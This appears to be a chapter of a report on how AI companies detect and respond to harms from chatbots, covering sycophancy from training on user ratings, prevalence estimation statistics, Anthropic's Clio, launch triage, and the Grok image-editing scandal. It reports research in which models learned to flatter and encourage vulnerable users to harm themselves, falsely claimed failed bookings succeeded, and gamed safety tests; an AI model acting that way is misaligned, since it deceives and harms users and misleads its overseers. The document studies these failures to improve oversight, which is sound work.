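Cheng and colleagues also checked how often models give such advice without being told to. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. This figure may be too high for newer models, since Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

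### Engagement and stated preference

Social media companies have faced the same problem for longer. Twitter's ranking system predicted which tweets a user would react to, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's choices with a list of the latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. In February 2023, 806 users judged the first ten tweets from each, in mixed order and without being told which tweets came from which source.

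The system's choices were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and both more partisan and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about that side by 0.17. These differences are small to moderate, but they apply to every ten tweets that a user reads. Both lists depended on whom people followed, so that choice can't explain the differences.

Earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking. But when Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users did not prefer the political tweets the system had picked.

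The researchers then made a third list from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's politics. Asking people what they want still seems to give better results than counting their reactions.

### When a signal becomes a target

Thumbs-up ratings are more reliable when nobody is trying to increase them. If a developer only monitors the ratings, a sudden fall may be informative. Training a model to raise them will encourage any behaviour that does so, including flattery.

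OpenAI said that adding the thumbs reward weakened its main one. In a simplified example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs reward makes up 10% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The order changes when the thumbs reward passes one third of the total, so a modest adjustment can reverse what the model learns even if users rate answers exactly as before.

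The A/B tests were unlikely to correct this mistake, because OpenAI judged them partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used in training. It also looked at side-by-side preferences and how much people used each version, and flattery can improve both. A check is much more useful when it measures something that the training did not reward.

A company can also select for flattery without training on ratings. The researcher Daniel Paleka has argued that repeated A/B testing selects for retention, the share of users who come back. Suppose a company tests five candidates for each update and releases the one with the highest retention, and the correlation between retention and flattery is only 0.3. The best of five candidates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on retention, so it will on average be 0.3 × 1.16 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than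 the average candidate.

Probably nobody would notice a difference that small. But if each winner is the starting point for the next update and the candidates vary as much as before, five updates increase flattery by about 1.7 standard deviations. The fifth winner would then be more flattering than about 96% of the original candidates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT by May 2025, though it also used other criteria to choose them. A company can detect this drift by comparing each new version with a much older one as well as the previous one.

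The harm may also fall on a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. The researchers made only 2% of these users likely to reward encouragement, and described this group in the prompts as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice.

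This model did no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved its test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. A developer who relied on the scores would have thought the problem had got better.

The researchers also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings and backfired in others. In a booking task, a model trained on ratings had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When trained with the filter, the model stopped making this claim but talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

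In their 2024 work, Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it will. They are still a good reason not to judge a model trained on ratings by its average behaviour.

Training on human preferences does not always make matters worse. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will favour and supplies a reward during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The study generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to draw a disempowering reply from Claude, then used the preference model to choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. That is better than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it also means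 that the preference model did not discourage the behaviour. The prompts were artificial and the software that graded the answers was inconsistent, so a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

### Whether users should decide for themselves

People also return to a product because it is useful. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable, since someone who gets a clear explanation of their blood test will probably ask about the next one. A company that ignored falling retention would miss many ordinary faults.

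Retention looks the same for this person as for someone who returns for flattery, though, and companies have a strong financial reason to assume that users return for good reasons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced unprecedented competition and that its newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

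A second argument is that adults are entitled to judge their own interests. In 2020, OpenAI's staff debated whether to let Replika, a companion app, use the company's technology. Some thought it too risky, while others thought adults should be allowed to do as they wished. A developer that overrules users because it thinks it knows better may be wrong, and it sees only a small part of their lives.

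GPT-4o's users protested both times OpenAI moved to withdraw the model. After OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported on a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman brought the model back within days. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes thousands of messages about the model during a live podcast with Altman. By OpenAI's figures, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that could be about 100,000 people.

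These protests are good evidence that people valued the model, but they don't show whether it was good for them, because people it helped and people who had become dependent on it would both have protested. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that others might grieve for it as they would for a friend. Withdrawing even a harmful model can therefore do harm.

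OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The research doesn't show whether heavy use made them lonelier or lonely people used ChatGPT more.

The argument from choice is strongest when people know what they are choosing. If an adult picks a chatbot that openly plays a devoted friend, a company should be slow to overrule that decision. But someone who asks whether they treated their sister badly wants to know the answer, and a flattering reply doesn't provide it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest", so they had not knowingly chosen flattery.

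A company may be able to keep much of what users valued without the flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, whether the reply took people's side affected whether they felt in the right or wanted to make amends, but a warm, friendly style made no significant difference. Many of GPT-4o's defenders said they missed its warmth, and a chatbot can be warm while telling someone to apologise. OpenAI now lets users choose a friendlier tone, which seems a better compromise than making every answer cold or every answer agreeable. However, some of GPT-4o's defenders also objected to the newer models' safeguards against close relationships with the chatbot, and a change of tone would not satisfy them.

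### Later surveys, long-term measures and blocking tests

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The simplest way to measure this is to ask people again later. A user who was delighted with an angry message to a friend may regret it a month after sending it, which a later survey would show but an instant rating would not.

It would not catch false beliefs that people still hold. It may also miss the people worst affected, if they have stopped using the product or don't want to discuss what happened. Questions about events are therefore more useful than questions about satisfaction. A company could ask whether the user sent the message and whether the two friends are still in touch. Users can answer these questions correctly even if they still think the advice was excellent.

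Long-term retention is a poor way to detect harms that users approve of. Bing's engineers could use return visits to detect bad search results because people who can't find what they want tend to leave. But people tend to stay with a chatbot they have become dependent on, so a longer test may make a harmful version look even better.

A company could give people different versions at random for several weeks and then compare their loneliness or wellbeing. To look for a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, it needs about 1,600 people for each version. But if a version lowers wellbeing by a full standard deviation for 2% of users and has no effect on the rest, the average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, and the company needs about 39,000 people for each version. It would do better to recruit people who are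 likely to be vulnerable and study them separately, with safeguards.

Tests for a specific harm do not depend on users' approval. To test for flattery, a company could take 500 disputes in which most people think the writer is in the wrong, and block any version that sides with the writer in more than 10% of them. A version with a true rate of 15% would side with about 75 writers, give or take 8, so it would almost certainly fail. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested averaged 51%, and most would have failed by a wide margin.

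Such a test finds only the harms its designers thought to include, and only in the kinds of conversation it covers. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A test of single questions would have missed this weakness. Williams and colleagues' results suggest also asking the same question as a confident user and as a dependent one, then comparing the answers. Developers should also keep some test questions out of training, or the model may learn to pass the test and still flatter people elsewhere.

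The power to block a launch matters as much as the test. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's experts thought that HH felt wrong, but the company gave more weight to good A/B results and released it. Under the rules it announced afterwards, the experts' concerns alone could have stopped the release. A company is more likely to follow such a rule if it sets the pass mark before anyone sees the A/B results, because people who know that users love a new version will be tempted to explain away a bad score.

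## Measuring how common a harm is

Complaints, press reports and ratings depend on what people notice, mind or enjoy. To estimate a harm's prevalence, the share of users or conversations it affects, a company can draw a random sample of uses and classify each one, regardless of what the user said or felt about it.

Every day for over a year, Pinterest, an image-sharing website, has estimated what share of views go to content that breaks a given rule (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Across its rules, this share correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. This may be because, as Dobi and colleagues note, many people don't report harmful content and some are looking for it.

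### From a definition to an estimate

The company first has to define the harm clearly enough that two people reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether it occurred. This is difficult for psychological harm, which depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for eight things a chatbot might do that could lead to harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human company. A single reply of this kind may be harmless, so the paper treats the results as a measure of risk that a company can track over time.

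If a harm affects 700 of a million accounts, a simple random sample of 11,800 will include only about eight affected accounts. Pinterest therefore gives items that its safety software scores as risky a higher chance of selection, then gives each of them less weight in the estimate. In its regular runs, this made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

A chatbot company could do the same with accounts. Suppose its software puts 20,000 accounts in a high-risk group that contains 650 of the 700 cases. The company samples one in ten of these accounts and one in 100 of the other 980,000, again 11,800 accounts in total. Each sampled case counts as 10 if it comes from the high-risk group and as 100 if it comes from the rest. The estimate is still right on average, and its typical error falls from about 240 accounts to about 100.

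A language model then labels the sample. Before Pinterest relies on a model for a new rule, it compares the model's labels with the majority of three human labels. Afterwards, people keep labelling a random part of the daily sample, because accuracy can change when the content or the model changes. Using the model costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

The human labels show how often the model is wrong, so the company can correct for its errors. Let p be the true prevalence, q the share of accounts the model flags, s the share of real cases it catches, and f its false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaffected accounts it wrongly flags. Then

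q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The company should also give an interval around p that allows for chance variation in both the human checks and the sample.

The correction can make a large difference even for common conditions. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that processed 2,977 UK police incident logs and found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of incidents. Adjusting for the model's errors lowered the estimate to 22.9%, with a 95% interval from 19.4% to 26.7%.

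### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Rare harms are much harder to measure. Suppose a harm affects 700 of a million accounts (0.07%), and the model flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It correctly flags 630 accounts and wrongly flags about 1,000, so about six in ten flags are false.

The company sees 1,629 flags, or 0.163% of accounts. If it knows both error rates, the formula gives the right answer, since (0.163% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.07%. The table shows what the company would conclude from the same flags if it assumed other false-alarm rates.

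| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated number of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18% | 1,810 |
| 0.05% | 0.13% | 1,260 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 0.07% | 700 |
| 0.15% | 0.01% | 140 |
| 0.17% | Below zero | Impossible |

A mistake about the share of real cases the model catches matters much less. If the company assumed 80% instead of 90%, it would estimate 790 accounts.

Human checks rarely measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. If the true rate is 0.1%, people who check 10,000 unaffected accounts should find about ten false alarms, but they could easily find 5 or 15 by chance and estimate the rate at 0.05% or 0.15%. To get within 10% of the true rate, they would have to check about 400,000 accounts. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that uses a model to find pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless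 for a condition found in about one case in 1,000, unless the model makes almost no false alarms. The count would still be usable if the company knew the false-alarm rate very precisely, but few companies will know it that well.

Checking the flagged accounts takes less work. If people examine 400 of the 1,629 and find that 155 are real cases, the model has caught about 630, give or take 70. This corrects for false alarms but not for cases the model missed. In this example, the model missed 70 cases among more than 998,000 unflagged accounts, so people who check 10,000 of those accounts have about an even chance of finding none. If they find none, the model could still have missed as many as 300.

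Akpinar and colleagues tried their detectors on existing collections of conversations but checked only the replies that the detectors had flagged. As they acknowledge, this meant they could not estimate how common the behaviours were. Their best detector had a precision of 86% on a separate test set, but they had deliberately filled that set with examples of the behaviours. In ordinary conversations, where the behaviours are rarer, a larger share of its flags would be false.

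When faults are common, missed cases become a bigger problem than false alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model used to judge the work of AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge catches only 20% of faults, never raises a false alarm and flags 10% of the agents' replies, then about 50% of all the replies are faulty. The paper offers this calculation only as a rough illustration, but it rightly concludes that a company whose judge misses most faults learns very little when the judge flags almost nothing.

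If the false-alarm rate is steady, a company can still notice a change in prevalence, as with detectors of dissatisfaction, but the change will look smaller than it is. If the true prevalence in the example doubled to 0.14%, the share of flagged accounts would rise by only 39%. A new labelling model with a different false-alarm rate could also create a false trend. When Pinterest's estimate jumps, the company relabels the same items, and experts check the ones that affect the estimate most.

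### Estimates for ChatGPT and Claude

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The table gives the figures from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
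| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the shares cannot be added to get a total. OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It also says it must tolerate some false positives, but it published no error rates or uncertainty intervals. A false-positive rate of 0.05%, if OpenAI did not correct for it, would mean that about 70% of the users it counted as showing signs of psychosis or mania were false positives.

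The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Someone with signs of psychosis may have been ill already, and ChatGPT may have persuaded them to see a doctor. The weekly figure isn't enough to calculate a yearly one, either. If the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the share over a year is still 0.07%, but if they are different people each week, it is about 3.6%.

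OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users. At the October rates, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show heightened attachment. The rates may have changed along with the models and users, but neither the February update nor OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, gave new ones. The May publication pointed out that some risks emerge only across separate conversations that may each look harmless, so a company that samples single conversations would miss them.

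*Who's in Charge?* provides the best estimates for Claude, based on a random sample of 1.5 million conversations. Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

The rates differ widely between subjects. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. A company that watched only the overall rate could therefore see it fall just because more programmers had signed up.

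With 1.5 million conversations, the sampling error in the 0.076% rate is only about 0.004 percentage points either way. Labelling errors could be much larger, and the published intervals don't include them. To check the labels, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Claude gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time. A check this small cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, which would account for about 40% of the severe cases. The rate could also be too low, because a cheaper model first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant. In a test, it discarded about 12% of those that the full method would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The paper warns against treating its rates as precise, and the evidence supports about as much as "roughly one in 1,000 or fewer".

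The researchers also looked for a trend, but only in conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. Moderate or severe potential became more common in them between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude's behaviour or its users may have changed, or different people may simply have been leaving ratings. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, people may rate fewer conversations about code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. A company can avoid this problem by estimating prevalence from a random sample every month and keeping the results, even if it deletes the conversations.

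### How Clio summarises conversations

The Claude study relied on Clio, a tool that lets Anthropic's staff study conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
3. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
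4. A model writes a title and a summary for each remaining group.
5. A model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Software arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

With Clio, an analyst might see that many people ask Claude to run a fantasy game, but not what any of them wrote. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects were known, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. It costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

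Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. However, they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from such summaries. The protections are weaker when Anthropic looks for abuse. In those runs it keeps small groups, skips the final audit and can link results to accounts, and a few authorised staff may read conversations the system has flagged.

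Clio can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. For example, Anthropic used it to find that its safety classifiers wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

However, Clio can easily miss rare harms. A harm that occurs in 0.07% of 100,000 conversations occurs in 70 of them. If Clio splits these into two groups of 35, and the minimum group size is 50, it discards both. Clio also can't show what a user really intended or did after the conversation, and Tamkin and colleagues say it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

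### Estimating what two channels both miss

If a company has two separate ways of finding cases, it can use the overlap to estimate how many cases both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that complaints identify 200 affected accounts, a classified random sample identifies 150, and 30 accounts appear in both. Complaints therefore caught 30 of the 150 cases in the sample, or 20%. If they also caught 20% of all cases, the total is

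200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The company knows of 320 different accounts (200 + 150 − 30) out of an estimated 1,000, so both channels have missed about 680. Because the overlap is only 30, the true total could be from about 700 to 1,300 given sampling error alone.

The overlap can also show that the classifier is missing cases. If the company sampled a quarter of all accounts and found 150 cases, multiplying by four gives 600. If the estimate from the overlap is 1,000, the classifier may be catching only 60% of the cases in the sample.

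The estimate will be too low if both channels tend to catch the same people. For example, users who write openly about their distress may be more likely to complain and easier for a classifier to recognise. In the table below, the classifier catches 90% of open users in the sample but only 15% of reserved ones.

| Affected users | Real cases | Found through complaints | Found in the sample | Found in both |
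|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 400 | 120 | 90 | 27 |
| Reserved | 1,600 | 80 | 60 | 3 |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 150 | 30 |

The company sees the same totals as before and again estimates 1,000 cases, half the true number. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answers, 400 and 1,600. But the company would have to know which users were reserved, and an overlap of three is too small for a reliable estimate.

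In this example, the bias comes from the classifier. If it detected open and reserved users equally well, the estimate would be about right even though open users complain more. The company can reduce the bias by having people label more of the sample, as long as those people recognise reserved users better than the classifier does.

Mistaken complaints, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If 50 of the 200 complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm, the correct estimate would be 150 × 150 / 30 = 750. The company should therefore verify complaints before counting them. It also has to link each complaint to an account, which it can't do if people complain anonymously.

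### Harms that sampling misses

A random sample represents only the conversations from which the company draws it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimates rates of misbehaviour from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Its sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Privacy is a good reason for some of these exclusions, but people may be especially likely to choose a Temporary Chat when they want to discuss something frightening or embarrassing.

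Some effects never appear in a conversation. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a study of cases at one large medical centre, in which 61% of the patients were having their first episode of psychosis. A chatbot company would struggle to learn this from transcripts, because users may not mention a diagnosis. The medical centre sees only people ill enough to need treatment, so it cannot work out the risk to an ordinary user.

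Outsiders can rarely check a company's estimates. Tamkin and colleagues say that AI companies are under competitive pressure not to release data on how people use their products, since rivals could learn about their customers. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures for sensitive rules confidential and publishes only relative ones. Researchers can study public collections of conversations, but the users in them differ from most people. WildChat, for example, contains many requests to write prompts for image generators. As a compromise, an independent auditor could draw the sample and check the labels on the company's premises, then publish the rates and error rates without the conversations.

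Finally, a company can't estimate how common a harm is until someone has described it. The first sign may be messages from users, as with the emails that OpenAI received in March 2025. A company should therefore read complaints for new kinds of harm as well as count them. When several people describe something unfamiliar, the company can define it from the clearest cases and then look for others in a random sample.

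## Deciding what to change and whom to tell

Estimating how common a harm is can take weeks, and the harm continues in the meantime. A company therefore often has to act before it knows how many people a fault affects, or even whether the fault exists.

### Which reports come first

Engineers who sort reports can ask how severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect, whether it would be reversible and how strong the evidence is. A workable rule is to restrict the feature the same day if a credible report describes grave, irreversible harm. The company can rank other reports by expected harm, which is the probability that the fault is real multiplied by the number of people affected and the damage to each.

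| Report | Damage if true | Evidence | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, found in the logs, in which a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines | Grave, possibly permanent | Conclusive that it happened once | Block answers about those medicines today, then measure |
| A viral screenshot of similar advice that nobody can find in the logs | Grave, possibly permanent | Weak | Investigate today and prepare a block |
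| 30 complaints about a missed tax deduction | Lost money, which an amended tax return can usually recover | Good | Warn users this week and look for others |
| 100 complaints about a button that moved | A few seconds a day | Conclusive | Reconsider at the next redesign |

A hundred complaints show clearly that people dislike the button's new position, but the company loses little by waiting a month. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chatbot regularly gives the dangerous advice, and that five people a day would end up in hospital if it did. The expected harm from each day of delay is then one hospital admission. Further reports would make the company more confident, but they might never arrive, because a patient who falls ill may not blame the chatbot.

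A prankster or a competitor could abuse this rule if any single report were enough to shut down a feature. A report should count as credible only if engineers can find the exchange in the logs or reproduce it, or if someone with relevant expertise vouches for it. Restrictions can also hurt people. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines will fail to warn some users about dangerous combinations, so the company should choose the narrowest restriction that covers the reported harm.

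### The cost of waiting

Suppose engineers think there is a 30% chance that a fault is real. If it is, it causes 50 serious cases a day, and they need three days to confirm it. The expected cost of waiting is

0.3 × 50 × 3 = 45 serious cases

The company has to weigh these 45 cases against three days without the feature. If 200,000 people use the feature each day, withdrawing it would lose them 600,000 person-days of use, or about 13,000 for each serious case the company can expect to prevent. Withdrawal is clearly right if the feature turns photos of pets into cartoons. But if it helps people with diabetes calculate their insulin, some users might come to harm without it, so the company should look for a narrower measure.

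Both costs grow with the number of days, so the length of the wait cancels out. Withdrawal is the better choice if

p > W / (c × H)

where p is the probability that the fault is real, W the cost of one day without the feature, c the number of cases a day if the fault is real, and H the damage done by one case, in the same units as W. If the company considers a serious case as bad as 20,000 people losing the feature for a day, the threshold is 200,000 / (50 × 20,000) = 20%, and a 30% chance justifies withdrawal. If it sets the figure at 10,000, the threshold is 40%, and it should keep the feature running while it checks.

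Nobody can set H precisely, but a company that chooses a figure in advance will find it harder to lower it when a popular feature is at stake. The company should also try higher values of c, since it may have guessed c from the complaints it received when most victims never complained.

Partial measures can be better than either choice. A filter that stops 80% of the cases would reduce the expected number from 45 to 9 and leave most users unaffected. A test that took one day instead of three would reduce it from 45 to 15.

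### Comparing the remedies

The speeds in this table are rough, because they depend on what the company has prepared.

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hours | People learn to ignore warnings | Works only while people read and heed it |
| Prompt change | Hours | May alter unrelated answers | Weak, since users can often talk the model out of it |
| Output filter | Hours for a word list, weeks for a trained classifier | Blocks some harmless output | Lasts until users find a way round it |
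| Feature withdrawal | Minutes, if engineers have built a switch | Everyone loses the feature | Complete while the feature is off |
| Rollback | Hours to a day or so | Loses improvements and may bring back old faults | Lasts until a new version repeats the mistake |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | May create new faults | Potentially the best, but only for cases like those in the training data |

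Lasting fixes tend to be slow, so a company often needs a temporary one to limit the harm until the lasting one is ready. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night and started the rollback on Monday. A temporary fix can easily become permanent. Google blocked the label "gorilla" in Google Photos in 2015, and reporters found in 2023 that the app still could not find gorillas.

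Warnings work for harms that users can avoid once they know about them, such as a missed deduction, but they don't help someone whose photograph a stranger is editing. None of the remedies on the list can undo what the system has already done, such as sending an email or publishing an image, so there is reason to act earlier when the damage is permanent.

### What staged rollouts and waiting periods miss

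A staged rollout limits the damage from an undetected fault. Suppose a fault would cause 50 serious cases a day at full release. If the company releases the new version to 1% of users for two days and then to 10% for three, it can expect 1 + 15 = 16 cases, compared with 250 if everyone had the new version for those five days.

However, the company benefits only if it learns of the fault before the full release. If 6% of the people harmed report it, there is about a 38% chance that no report arrives in those five days. Keeping the release at 10% for another week would reduce that chance to about 5%. It would also lead to 35 more cases, which is fewer than the fault would cause in one day at full release.

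Some harms take longer to appear than any practical waiting period, such as the dependence on a chatbot that a user may develop over several months. Other harms grow once a feature becomes popular and people copy one another. Staged rollouts can also miss harm to people who don't use the product. If a user in the test group edits a stranger's photograph, the stranger may be in the other group or in neither, so comparing the two groups' complaints won't show the harm. Some changes, such as the load-balancing change that worsened Anthropic's routing fault, never go through a staged rollout.

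### Grok's image editing, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which is led by Elon Musk and closely tied to his social network X. People can use Grok through its app and website, through a chatbot inside X, or by mentioning the @Grok account, which replies in public. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI gave X users a button for editing any image they saw there. Many people asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and some asked it to do the same to children.

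The most detailed official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The companies said they learned of the problem on 28 December, the day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, apparently aged between 12 and 16, in sexualised clothing.

Under the rule above, this one image justified switching off image editing at once. The harm was grave, a published image is hard to withdraw, and the evidence was on X's own site. The editing button was less than a week old, so few people could have relied on it yet. Instead, X began a "crisis protocol", in which staff searched for offending posts and acted against the users responsible. According to the commissioner, the companies took more than ten days to introduce technical restrictions, although they told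 a Dutch court that they had strengthened the safeguards for minors on about 4 January.

The delay was costly. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the @Grok account in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, took a random sample of 20,000 images made between 29 December and 8 January. It considered 65% of them sexualised, and 101 were sexualised images of children. That implies about 23,000 such images of children in total, or roughly 2,100 a day. (Sampling error alone would allow a total between about 19,000 and 28,000.)

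A company that looked only at usage of X would have considered the feature a success. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. A random sample of images would have revealed the problem sooner. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, reports that 53% of 20,000 @Grok images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, and that simple requests were enough to produce them.

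The first public restriction was a paywall. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, the @Grok account stopped making images for people without a paid subscription. Fortune (2026) noted that this in theory made abusers easier to identify. But paying users could still make images, and the standalone app remained free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

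The companies told the Canadian commissioner that on 8 January they also blocked requests to @Grok for sexualised images of identifiable people. This seems to have worked fairly well on that public account, where the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall may explain part of the fall, if subscribers tended to ask for different things.

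On 14 January, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported. The companies told the commissioner that they had extended the block to the chatbot inside X and to the standalone product that day. Journalists soon found gaps:

- Conger and colleagues found that @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.
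- The Verge's reporters could still undress images of women in Britain using free accounts, according to TechSpot.
- On 16 January, The Guardian reported that it had made videos of real women stripping to bikinis and posted them on X.
- The Verge later found that Grok still undressed men, as Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* recounts.

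In the most systematic of these retests, reported in Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, often after a reporter had said the person did not consent or was vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, it did so in 29 of 43. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence of improvement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request, which suggests stricter safeguards were feasible.

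In February, Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, took the companies to court. The companies' lawyers wrote on 6 March that they "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make such images, and said the worldwide safeguards had been in place since "at least 20 January". On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), issued on 26 March, banned xAI from generating, without consent, undressing images of people living in the Netherlands, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. The penalty for breaking the ban was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

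xAI had argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The first half of that argument is probably true of any image generator. It is a poor defence here, because the failures were common and easy to produce, and the judge pointed out that it also contradicted the companies' claim that such images were impossible to make.

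Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that the companies behind Grok suspend its image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, and described further restrictions instead. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) explains that he had no power to compel them. They did agree to quarterly reports and independent audits. In June he concluded that they had still not shown that their safeguards were effective.

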